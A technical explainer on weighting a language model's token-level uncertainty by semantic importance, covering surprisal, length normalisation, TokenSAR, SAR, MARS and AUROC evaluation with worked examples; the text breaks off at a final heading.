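# Weighting a Language Model's Token-Level Uncertainty by How Much Each Token Matters to Meaning

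## What does uncertainty about single tokens tell us, and why weight it?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it uses the question and the text it has written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one and adds it to the text. The model already computes these probabilities to write its answer, and researchers also use them to guess which answers are wrong. This is called uncertainty quantification, and its aim is to let people check the doubtful answers and accept the rest.

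A token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth, often because there were several good ways to phrase the same thing. One family of methods tries to correct for this by altering a finished answer one piece at a time, measuring how much the meaning changes, and giving the most weight to the tokens that change it most.

### From token probabilities to one score

Write pᵢ for the probability the model gave to the i-th token of its answer, given the question and all the earlier tokens. The surprisal of that token is

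surprisal = −log pᵢ

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9.

Surprisal depends only on the token the model actually wrote. Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at that position:

Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Token entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might have written at that point, and it can differ a lot from the surprisal of the token it did write. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, and then samples the unlikely one. The surprisal is 2.30, but the token entropy is only 0.33. Papers use these names inconsistently. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR; Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "token entropy" to mean surprisal, while *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*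 (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two separately.

To get from tokens to a whole answer of n tokens, multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so −log P is just the surprisals added up. Long answers therefore look worse than short ones, since every extra token can only lower P. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, who worked on machine translation and speech recognition, dealt with this by dividing by the length:

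length-normalised score = (1/n) × Σ −log pᵢ

Every token now has the same weight, 1/n. Dividing by length assumes that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*. This is only sometimes roughly true. In their tests, dividing by length had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage with both short and long reference answers. It had no effect on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly a word or two.

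All of these scores need access to token probabilities. Duan and colleagues wrote that commercial providers widely supported such access, but that now seems less certain. In two developer forum threads, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* and *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's reasoning models do not return these probabilities.

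### The problem with "of"

Duan and colleagues illustrate the case for weighting with the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" The model answers "density of an object". The word "density" carries nearly all of the answer's meaning, but the token with the very large surprisal is "of".

Some invented probabilities show why weighting matters. In case A the model is confident about "density" and unsure about "of", and in case B the reverse is true.

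| Token | Probability, case A | Surprisal, case A | Probability, case B | Surprisal, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| of | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| an | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| object | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The surprisals in each column add up to 2.74, so both answers get a length-normalised score of 0.68. Anyone reading the answers would want to check only case B, but the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

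The obvious repair is to replace 1/n with a weight wᵢ for each token, where the weights add up to 1:

weighted score = Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

A survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, expresses the same idea as a product, with each probability raised to the power of its weight. If "density" has a weight of 0.7 and the other three tokens have 0.1 each, case A scores 0.41 and case B scores 1.66. A person chose those weights by looking at the sentence, but a usable method has to find them automatically. TokenSAR, the token-level part of SAR, does this by deleting each token and measuring how much the meaning changes.

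A model's uncertainty about a token like "of" may have nothing to do with the facts. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty that are combined in a single token's probability: which claim to make next, how to word a claim, and which fact is correct. Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the answer is true, and the paper treats the rest as noise.

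To estimate how large this noise is, Duan and colleagues had OPT-13b, an open model, write ten answers to each CoQA question. They scored each token's importance by deletion, sorted the tokens into ten bins from least to most important, and added up the share of the uncertainty in each bin. Most tokens mattered very little to the meaning, and together they carried most of the uncertainty. Because the researchers summed within each bin instead of averaging, the result partly reflects how many filler tokens there are, and it doesn't show that a typical filler token is more surprising than a typical keyword. But a score that averages over the whole answer depends on these sums, so filler tokens still distort it.

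The evidence from long chains of reasoning is more mixed. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens in such text have high entropy, and treats those tokens as forks where the reasoning can branch. On that view, high uncertainty is a decent guide to importance. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the next move have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. Most high-entropy tokens affect only the phrasing.

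The mismatch between entropy and importance also goes the other way. *When Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, over 40% had low importance. Among the 30% with the lowest entropy, over 35% had high importance. The paper uses a proxy for importance computed from the model's attention and studies tokens in prompts, so this is only indirect evidence about answers.

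Wen and colleagues give an example in which equal weighting makes a harmless word add more to the uncertainty score than a mistake. A Llama model had to track players swapping positions in a team. It correctly placed Alice at right midfielder and Claire in goal, swapped them, and then wrote that Claire was now *left* midfielder. The wrong word had a probability of 0.773, a surprisal of 0.26. The model later began its closing sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252 and a surprisal of 1.38. "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) were close behind, and all three openings led to the same conclusion. "At" therefore adds more than five times as much to the length-normalised score as the mistake does.

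### How researchers test a score

An uncertainty score is useful if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. To test this, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and compare the labels with the scores.

The labelling is harder than it sounds, because a right answer can take many forms. One quick approach is to measure word overlap. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps, and turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. The researcher then picks a cut-off. Suppose the reference for the question above is the single word "density". The answer "density of an object" contains the whole reference, but only one of its four words matches. The usual form of Rouge-L balances those two facts and gives a score of 0.4. That answer counts as right for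 Kuhn and colleagues, who accept anything above 0.3, but wrong under the 0.5 cut-off that Duan and colleagues use in their main results.

The other common approach is to show a second language model the question, the answer and the reference, and ask it whether the answer is correct. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 38.8% used such a judge model, 28.3% used an overlap measure and 9% used human labels. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automated labels checked them against human judgments. That is little validation, given that *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found substantial disagreement between overlap measures and judge models, and that bad labels can change which method ranks first.

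About 60% of the papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen answer labeled wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen answer labeled right. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one.

In an example with five answers, two are wrong, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are right, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

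AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. Importance weights can raise it only by moving some wrong answers past some right ones. If case B above turned out to be wrong and case A right, the length-normalised score would tie them, which counts as half a pair, and the weighted score would put them in the correct order. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a score of, say, 0.7 corresponds to any particular chance of error.

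### Comparing meanings

Measuring "how far the meaning moves" requires a second model to compare two texts. Three kinds are in common use. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) is the standard early example. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and returns a single score. It tends to be more accurate but is far slower on large collections, because every pair needs its own run. Clustering 10,000 sentences this way takes about 65 hours, compared with 5 seconds to compute their embeddings, according to *Cross-Encoders*, a documentation page for the SentenceTransformers software library. A single short answer involves few pairs, and Duan and colleagues use a cross-encoder. An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) predicts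 whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike similarity, entailment has a direction. "Paris is the capital of France" implies "France has a capital", but the reverse doesn't hold.

Entailment models are the basis of semantic entropy, the main alternative to weighting tokens. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and it is still a standard baseline in late 2026, for instance in *LProp* (2026). The method samples several answers to the same question and groups two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. It then sums the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped into one with probability 0.9.

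Semantic entropy predicts fairly well whether a model's answer is right. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and ten samples per question, Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later used the idea to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

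Semantic entropy has drawbacks that token weighting avoids. It needs several answers, while a weighted score needs only one, and it gives one score for the whole question, so it can't show which word in a given answer is doubtful. It also doesn't fully solve the problem with "of". Each group's probability is still calculated by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, including filler, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that non-keywords still get too much attention. The grouping can also be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found the entailment step accurate 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Duan and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, looked at sentences averaging more than 20 tokens and judged about 36.7% of the entailment verdicts undesirable. Length probably explains much of the gap.

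### Two meanings of "perturbation"

Papers on uncertainty use the word "perturbation" for two quite different things, and it is easy to mix them up.

Much of the literature measures uncertainty by disturbing the language model or its input and checking whether the output changes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, add small random noise to a model's weights and measure how much the noisy copies disagree about each token. Wen and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of the tokens the model reads. In the midfielder example, one such disturbance cut the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, while "At" barely moved, from 0.252 to 0.248. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off some of the model's attention heads at random. Harmless variation in wording is a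 problem for this method too, so it has to discount swaps between near-synonyms such as "sleep" and "sleeping". Other methods disturb the question. *SPUQ* (2024) rewords it and checks whether the answer changes, and *Inv-Entropy* (2025) does something similar with nine paraphrases of each question.

Importance weighting deletes, masks or replaces a piece of the finished answer, without changing the language model or the question. A separate similarity model then compares the altered text with the original. The resulting score measures how much that piece matters to the answer's meaning, not how uncertain the language model was. Deleting "density" changes the meaning just as much whether the model gave the word a high or low probability, and only the word's surprisal distinguishes the two cases.

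## How does deleting a token show how much it matters?

TokenSAR scores an answer that a language model has already written, without generating more text. It uses each token's surprisal and a separate similarity model, which compares the answer with copies that are each missing one token. Duan and colleagues published it in 2023 and revised the paper in 2024. The paper also introduces SentSAR, which compares several answers to the same question, and SAR, which combines TokenSAR and SentSAR.

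### The calculation

Take a question x and an answer s with n tokens. Remove the i-th token and leave the others where they are. Then put the question in front of both the full answer and the shortened one, and give the two texts to a similarity model g, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The "relevance" of the token is one minus that number:

Rᵢ = 1 − g(x + s, x + s without token i)

If the text means much the same without the token, the similarity stays near 1 and the relevance is near 0. Repeat this for every token, then divide each relevance by the total to get the importance weights:

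wᵢ = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)

The score is the weighted sum of the surprisals:

TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. If all n tokens in an answer have the same relevance, each weight is 1/n and TokenSAR equals the length-normalised score.

The division also discards the absolute size of the relevances. Two tokens with relevances of 0.010 and 0.001 get the same weights as two tokens with 0.50 and 0.05. This matters in long texts, where removing one token out of forty usually changes very little and all the similarities can be close to 1. The weights then depend on small differences between nearly equal numbers. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) includes one long answer for which the weights are almost uniform.

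### A worked example

Here is the calculation for "density of an object", the answer to the question about mass and volume. All the numbers, including the similarities, are invented for illustration.

| Token removed | Probability | Surprisal | Similarity without it | Relevance | Weight | Weight × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.063 |
| of | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.115 |
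| an | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| object | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.032 |

The relevances add up to 0.80, so "density" gets a weight of 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. The last column adds up to 0.221, which is the TokenSAR score. The length-normalised score for the same answer is 0.684.

Swapping the probabilities of "density" and "of" makes the model confident about the filler word and unsure about the keyword. The length-normalised score stays at 0.684, but TokenSAR rises to 1.430, of which "density" contributes 1.382.

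The weighting doesn't completely remove the influence of filler. Before the swap, "of" makes up 84% of the total surprisal. With a weight of only 0.05, it still makes up 52% of the TokenSAR score, because the model is so confident about every other token in the answer. A surprising enough filler token can outweigh a keyword the model is confident about unless the filler's weight is almost exactly zero.

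### What does the comparing

For g, Duan and colleagues use a cross-encoder built on RoBERTa-large, a language model for reading text rather than writing it. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *stsb roberta large*, the cross-encoder has 355 million parameters and was trained on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists its test-set score as 91.47, the highest of the four models of this type on the page.

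The same page gives example scores from a smaller model in the family. "It's a wonderful day outside" scores 0.60 when paired with "It's so sunny today!" and 0.002 when paired with "He drove to work earlier." These are complete sentences about everyday things, whereas TokenSAR uses the model to compare a question and answer with a copy that has one token deleted.

The formulas leave some implementation details open. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.cross_encoder_similarity*, part of an open-source library of uncertainty methods, joins the prompt and the answer with a space and runs the cross-encoder once for each deleted token. It gives special tokens, such as an end-of-text marker, a similarity of 1 and therefore a weight of 0. Without that rule, a marker that readers don't see could contribute to the score.

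If an answer is a single token, deleting it would leave nothing to compare, so the code skips the comparison and assigns a similarity of 0.5. This value doesn't affect the result, because normalisation gives the only token a weight of 1 and TokenSAR equals that token's surprisal. Importance weighting therefore can't help with one-token answers. It can affect longer answers more, and Duan and colleagues found that moving from the length-normalised score to SAR changed the ranks of medium and long answers the most.

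### When weighting changes a ranking

A little algebra shows how far TokenSAR can move away from the length-normalised score:

TokenSAR − length-normalised score = Σ (wᵢ − 1/n) × (−log pᵢ)

Tokens raise the score if they have more than an equal share of the weight and lower it if they have less. The right-hand side is n times the covariance between weight and surprisal, so the difference is zero if the two are uncorrelated within an answer, however uneven the weights are. In the example, the difference is −0.463 before the swap and +0.746 after it.

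This correction raises the AUROC only if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, at least in pairs that the plain average misorders or ties. Adding about the same amount to every answer would leave the ranking almost unchanged. Showing that answers contain a lot of uncertain filler is therefore not enough, because wrong answers also need to have relatively more of their uncertainty on the tokens that matter.

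Duan and colleagues' measurement on OPT-13b mostly concerns the amount of filler. They call the mismatch between a token's importance and its effect on the score "generative inequality". For each token they calculate its relevance and its share of the answer's total surprisal:

uncertainty proportion = (−log pᵢ) / Σ (−log pⱼ), summed over every token j in the answer

The measurement's bins cover equal ranges of relevance, so most of the tokens, and with them most of the uncertainty, fall into the lowest bins. Suppose an answer has eight filler tokens with a surprisal of 0.5 each and two keywords with 0.8 each. The filler accounts for 4.0 of the total of 5.6, or 71%, even though each keyword is more uncertain than any filler token.

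Something like this seems to happen in the real data. An early version of the paper also reports the average within each bin, and on average the more relevant tokens have a slightly *higher* share of the uncertainty. The average is also hard to interpret, because short answers alone could produce part of the pattern. A token in a two-word answer tends to have both a large share of the surprisal and a high relevance because there is so little else in the answer.

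The measurement also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show that moving weight away from filler will improve detection. That requires the AUROC results, most of which involve a further step.

### SentSAR and SAR: comparing whole answers

SentSAR applies a similar idea to several sampled answers. If one answer resembles the others, and the others are probable, SentSAR treats it as less uncertain. For answer sⱼ, the relevance is now the sum of its similarities to the other answers, each multiplied by the other answer's probability:

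R(sⱼ) = Σ g(sⱼ, sₖ) × P(sₖ), summed over every other answer k

The uncertainty of that answer is

E(sⱼ) = −log( P(sⱼ) + R(sⱼ)/t )

and SentSAR is the average of E over all the sampled answers. The constant t controls how much the other answers count. Despite the shared word "relevance", no deletion takes place here, and filler tokens still count fully in each P.

Semantic entropy has much the same goal, but it places two answers either in the same group or in different groups, whereas SentSAR can treat them as 70% similar. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes SentSAR's extra term as a reward for consistency and calls its motivation more or less heuristic.

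Another invented example shows how the term works. A model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the first two are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. With t = 0.001, the value in the paper's experiments, the three values of E are −5.30, −6.15 and −4.94, and SentSAR is −5.47. If all three answers disagreed, with a similarity of 0.2 for every pair, SentSAR would be −4.61, which is higher and so more uncertain. The average negative log-probability is 1.54 in both cases and can't tell them apart. (Negative uncertainties look odd, but AUROC uses only the order.)

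With t this small, an answer's own probability hardly counts. For the second answer, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.2 + 470, where 0.2 is the answer's own probability. The first answer is more than twice as probable as the second, but the second comes out less uncertain because it has the more probable partner. In practice, the exact value of t makes little difference. On CoQA with OPT-13b, SAR has an AUROC of 0.753 with t = 0.001, 0.752 with t = 1 and 0.743 with t = 10.

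SAR combines the two levels. It turns each answer's TokenSAR score back into something that behaves like a probability,

P′(s) = exp(−TokenSAR(s))

and uses P′ in place of P everywhere in the SentSAR formulas. In the "density" example, P is 0.065 both before and after the swap, while P′ falls from 0.80 to 0.24. Uncertainty about a keyword therefore makes an answer less probable itself and also makes it count for less as support for the others.

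Implementers could copy an error from an early version of the paper, which expands the formula with the answer's own probability inside the sum. This contradicts the paper's definition of relevance. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.sar* follows the definition and uses the probabilities of the other answers.

### What each part gained

Duan and colleagues tested the scores on open models from 2022 and 2023, which are now several generations old. The instruction-tuned models, which had extra training to follow requests, were Vicuna at two sizes, WizardLM and LLaMA-2-chat. They were tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The "pre-trained" models, which lacked that extra training, were OPT at four sizes, tested on CoQA, and LLaMA at two sizes, tested on CoQA and TriviaQA. Each column below averages eight combinations of model and dataset. An answer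 counts as right if its Rouge-L score is above the cut-off.

| Score | Instruction-tuned models, cut-off 0.5 | Pre-trained models, cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, not normalised | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Length-normalised | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

The paper emphasises that SAR beats semantic entropy by 7.1 points on the instruction-tuned models. That gain doesn't come from token weighting, because SentSAR, which has no token weights, beats semantic entropy by 7.4 points. Adding the token weights made the average very slightly worse.

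TokenSAR on its own scores 0.003 higher than the best simple baseline in both columns, which means it puts three more pairs out of every thousand in the correct order. The tables have no error bars, and I doubt anyone would choose a method because of a difference that small.

TokenSAR does better against the length-normalised score, and this comparison is arguably fairer because both are averages over the answer. On the instruction-tuned models, TokenSAR is ahead by 0.034 on average and scores higher in seven of the eight combinations. But the simple sum of surprisals does almost as well as TokenSAR on these models, which suggests that the length-normalised score does worse mainly because it divides by length. Rouge-L could be part of the reason, since it gives lower scores to answers with many extra words. The sum of surprisals grows with length, so it can flag long answers without detecting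 any doubt about the facts.

On the pre-trained models, where dividing by length helps a lot, the token weights add very little. TokenSAR's lead over the length-normalised score ranges from −0.001 to 0.004 in the six combinations that use CoQA, and is 0.010 and 0.008 in the two that use TriviaQA. CoQA is also the dataset on which Duan and colleagues measured generative inequality, so a large amount of uncertain filler evidently didn't lead to better detection.

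Still, TokenSAR has a practical advantage, because a user may not know in advance which simple baseline to pick. The plain sum is better in one column and the length-normalised score in the other, and TokenSAR roughly matches the better of the two in both columns.

Comparing whole answers has a much larger and steadier effect. SentSAR, which starts from unnormalised probabilities, improves on unnormalised surprisal by 0.052 on the instruction-tuned models and 0.053 on the pre-trained ones. Adding the same kind of comparison to TokenSAR, which produces SAR, gains 0.046 and 0.027 respectively.

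The strongest evidence for token weights is the gain from SentSAR (0.696) to SAR (0.742) on the pre-trained models, but P′ both adds importance weights and removes P's length penalty. Dividing by length raises the score by 0.069 on these models when no answers are compared, so it could easily explain most of the 0.046 gain. The main comparisons don't include a version of SentSAR with ordinary length-normalised probabilities, which would separate the two effects.

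The average also hides a case where the combination lowered the score. For LLaMA-13b on TriviaQA, SAR scored 0.716, below SentSAR at 0.749 and semantic entropy at 0.758.

Even the ranking of the methods depends on the cut-off the researchers use to label the answers. On the pre-trained models, TokenSAR beats SentSAR by 0.715 to 0.696 with a cut-off of 0.3, but SentSAR wins by 0.718 to 0.705 with a cut-off of 0.5, although the models and their answers are the same. TokenSAR's lead over the length-normalised score is about 0.003 at either cut-off.

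### Which answer gets the score

In these experiments, Duan and colleagues marked one answer to each question right or wrong, the one the model produced by picking the most probable token at every step. To measure uncertainty, they sampled separate answers to the same question, ten for the three smaller OPT models and five for the rest.

This is a sensible way to test whether a model knows the answer to a question, but a less direct way to test whether the doubtful words in a *particular* answer reveal a mistake in it, as in the "density" example. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_sar* tests this more directly by applying the weights to the single most probable answer. The AUROCs that two papers report for "TokenSAR" can therefore measure somewhat different things.

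SAR needs more than one sampled answer, but not many. On OPT-13b and CoQA it scored 0.750 with five samples and kept improving with more, while some competing methods got slightly worse. But the cross-encoder has to process every token deletion in every sample.

Medical questions were harder. On MedQA, which draws on professional board exams, SAR scored between 0.598 and 0.635 across three instruction-tuned models, not far above guessing, and semantic entropy scored between 0.599 and 0.620. SAR did better on MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams, with 0.717 for Vicuna-13b and 0.702 for LLaMA-2-13b-chat, against 0.685 and 0.655 for semantic entropy. These results cover only the combined method, so they are not evidence for token weights in particular. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* later found that adjusting token probabilities by semantic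 importance seemed counterproductive in most settings.

### Swapping the similarity model

Since every weight comes from the similarity model, a different model could give different weights and a different score. Duan and colleagues tried four with SAR, using the CoQA questions and a cut-off of 0.5. These are the results for answers written by OPT-13b:

| Similarity model | Type | AUROC of SAR |
|---|---|---|
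| RoBERTa-large | Cross-encoder | 0.753 |
| MiniLM | Sentence encoder | 0.741 |
| MPNet | Sentence encoder | 0.740 |
| OPT-13b | The language model itself | 0.733 |

All four beat semantic entropy, which scored 0.725. The cross-encoder also ranked first, and OPT-13b last, on answers written by the other three sizes of OPT. Duan and colleagues say OPT-13b did worse because it wasn't trained to judge similarity.

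SAR is thus fairly robust to the choice of similarity model, although the spread of 0.020 is several times larger than TokenSAR's lead over the best simple baseline. The test provides weaker evidence about the importance weights themselves. SAR uses the similarity model both to compare an answer with its shortened copies and to compare the sampled answers with each other. Each swap changed both comparisons, so the differences could come entirely from the second, which seems to account for most of SAR's advantage.

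## What changes when importance is judged against the question?

A language model asked "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" might answer "Mars is the Red Planet". Everything after "Mars" repeats the question or makes the sentence grammatical. But "Red Planet" carries much of the sentence's meaning, so a method that weights tokens by meaning alone could give it a large share of the weight. Bakman and colleagues' method, MARS (meaning-aware response scoring), is meant to give most of the weight to "Mars".

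TokenSAR also includes the question in its comparisons, but its cross-encoder rates how similar two texts are overall, not whether both answer the same question. According to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), MARS emphasises tokens that help answer the query, while TokenSAR emphasises semantically significant tokens.

### A model that compares answers

MARS replaces the cross-encoder with BEM (BERT matching), a model for grading question-answering systems. Bulian, Buck and colleagues built it in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). They showed people a question, a passage, a reference answer and a system's answer, and asked whether the system's answer would tell the questioner at least as much as the reference answer, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous.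 They then trained BERT, a language model for reading text, on 9,090 examples to predict these judgments.

This definition of a good answer suits deletion because it is directional. An answer can drop words from the reference and still get full credit, as long as those words are irrelevant to the question. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers", since the question already supplies the missing word. The two answers would not be equivalent if the question were about schools.

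BEM agreed with the human verdicts 90.7% of the time when given the question and 89.3% without it, so most of its accuracy comes from comparing the two answers. The question may have added little because the correct verdict depends on it for few of the test pairs.

MARS also uses BEM on text unlike its training data. BEM was trained on short extracts from Wikipedia passages, while MARS gives it whole sentences with a piece missing. Bulian and colleagues warn that equivalence between long answers could be harder to determine.

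### From verdict to weight

MARS first splits the answer into phrases with Flair, an existing language-processing tool. It then removes one phrase and gives BEM the question, the full answer and the shortened answer. The full answer takes the place of the reference, so the method needs no known correct answer, but it also can't check whether the answer is right. In the wrong answer "Venus is the Red Planet", the important word would still be "Venus".

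BEM returns a number oₖ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer without phrase k is still good. The phrase's raw importance is 1 − oₖ. A softmax then turns the raw values into shares that add up to 1:

uₖ = exp((1 − oₖ)/τ) / Σ exp((1 − oⱼ)/τ), summed over every phrase j

The temperature τ is 0.01, which makes the shares very uneven. If one phrase's raw importance is 0.01 higher than another's, its share is 2.7 times as large. A difference of 0.05 makes the share 148 times as large, and a difference of 0.10 makes it about 22,000 times as large. TokenSAR instead divides each raw importance by the total, which preserves the ratios.

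The tokens in a phrase split its share equally. MARS then averages each token's share, u, with an equal share of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, the final weight is

w = 1/(2L) + u/2

Half of the total weight is therefore spread evenly across the tokens, so a token that BEM wrongly scores as unimportant still keeps some weight. The score is the weighted sum of surprisals, as in TokenSAR.

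In this example the BEM outputs are invented, and each word is one token:

| Phrase | BEM output without it | Raw importance | Share of u | Final weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| the Red Planet | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Suppose the model gave "Mars" a probability of 0.3 and each of the other tokens 0.95. The length-normalised score is 0.28, and the MARS score is 0.74.

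With such a low temperature, one phrase tends to get almost all of u. That works if the answer is a single name. But if a question asks for two facts whose phrases have raw importances of 0.90 and 0.80, the second phrase gets almost none of u and keeps only its equal share.

The order of the steps also affects the weights. The published pseudocode divides a phrase's raw importance among its tokens before applying the softmax. A four-token name with a raw importance of 0.90 would then enter the softmax as four values of 0.225, and a single-token word with a raw importance of 0.30 would get about 450 times as much weight as the whole name. Applying the softmax to phrases first, as in the formula above, avoids this.

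Running BEM once per phrase is slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the whole procedure. It is a 110-million-parameter version of BERT that predicts whether each token begins a new phrase and how important the token is. The training data came from running the full procedure on answers by four 7-billion-parameter models to about 157,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The trained model processes the question and answer once, without deleting anything. For "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan", in reply to a question about Japan's capital, it gives "Tokyo" 0.994 of u.

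### Why phrases work better than tokens

Deleting one token at a time can miss that a name is important. If the question is who wrote Hamlet and the answer is "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare", the sentence still names the right person without "William", so "William" looks unimportant. The same can happen when a name is split into several tokens, because the remaining tokens may be enough to identify it. Deleting the whole phrase avoids the problem.

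Bakman and colleagues compared the two approaches on TriviaQA. The "single answer" rows below score only the model's most likely answer. The other rows use MARS instead of the length-normalised score inside semantic entropy.

| Setting | Plain | Token weights | Phrase weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, single answer | 0.7018 | 0.7253 | 0.7506 |
| Mistral-7b, single answer | 0.7255 | 0.7531 | 0.7797 |
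| Llama2-7b, semantic entropy | 0.8110 | 0.8155 | 0.8222 |
| Mistral-7b, semantic entropy | 0.8217 | 0.8325 | 0.8363 |

For single answers, grouping tokens into phrases accounts for about half of the total gain. The comparison changes only whether tokens or phrases are deleted, so it is some of the clearest evidence for any design choice in these methods.

A second test varied how a phrase's weight is shared among its tokens. Giving all the weight to the most uncertain token scored 0.7513 on Llama2-7b, about the same as equal sharing. Giving it all to the least uncertain token scored 0.6992, slightly below the plain average.

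The paper explains this with the answer "Shakespeare", split into "Shake" and "-speare". Once the model has written "Shake", the rest is almost certain. If "Shake" has a probability of 0.2 and "-speare" 0.999, their surprisals are 1.61 and 0.001, so nearly all the uncertainty about the name is in the first token. Putting the weight on "-speare" discards that information. Sharing the weight equally lowers the score to an average of 0.81, and lower still for names with more tokens, but this did little harm on Llama2-7b.

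### How much MARS gains

Across five open models and three sets of questions, MARS raised the AUROC for single answers by an average of 2.8 points. The gain was 4.9 points on TriviaQA, 2.4 on Natural Questions and 1.3 on WebQA. The small importance model was trained on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions but not from WebQA, which might explain part of the difference.

The gains with semantic entropy were much smaller, averaging 0.7 points and never exceeding 1.5. Grouping several answers by meaning probably already removes some of the noise the weights are meant to reduce. Bakman and colleagues suggest that MARS on a single answer can perform about as well as ordinary semantic entropy, which takes far more computation. On TriviaQA, that is roughly true for Llama2-7b-chat (0.742 for MARS against 0.762 for semantic entropy) but not for Llama2-7b (0.751 against 0.811).

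Medical questions were again harder. Working with two doctors, the team picked 415 questions from MedMCQA that have a clear answer without the multiple-choice options, and gave them to a medical version of Llama 2. MARS raised the single-answer AUROC from 0.6241 to 0.6289, but with so few questions, a difference this small could easily be chance. Using MARS with semantic entropy gave a larger gain, from 0.6289 to 0.6448. The paper suggests that medical answers are difficult because they often need several sentences of explanation, whereas a trivia answer usually has one key phrase.

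### One score per word

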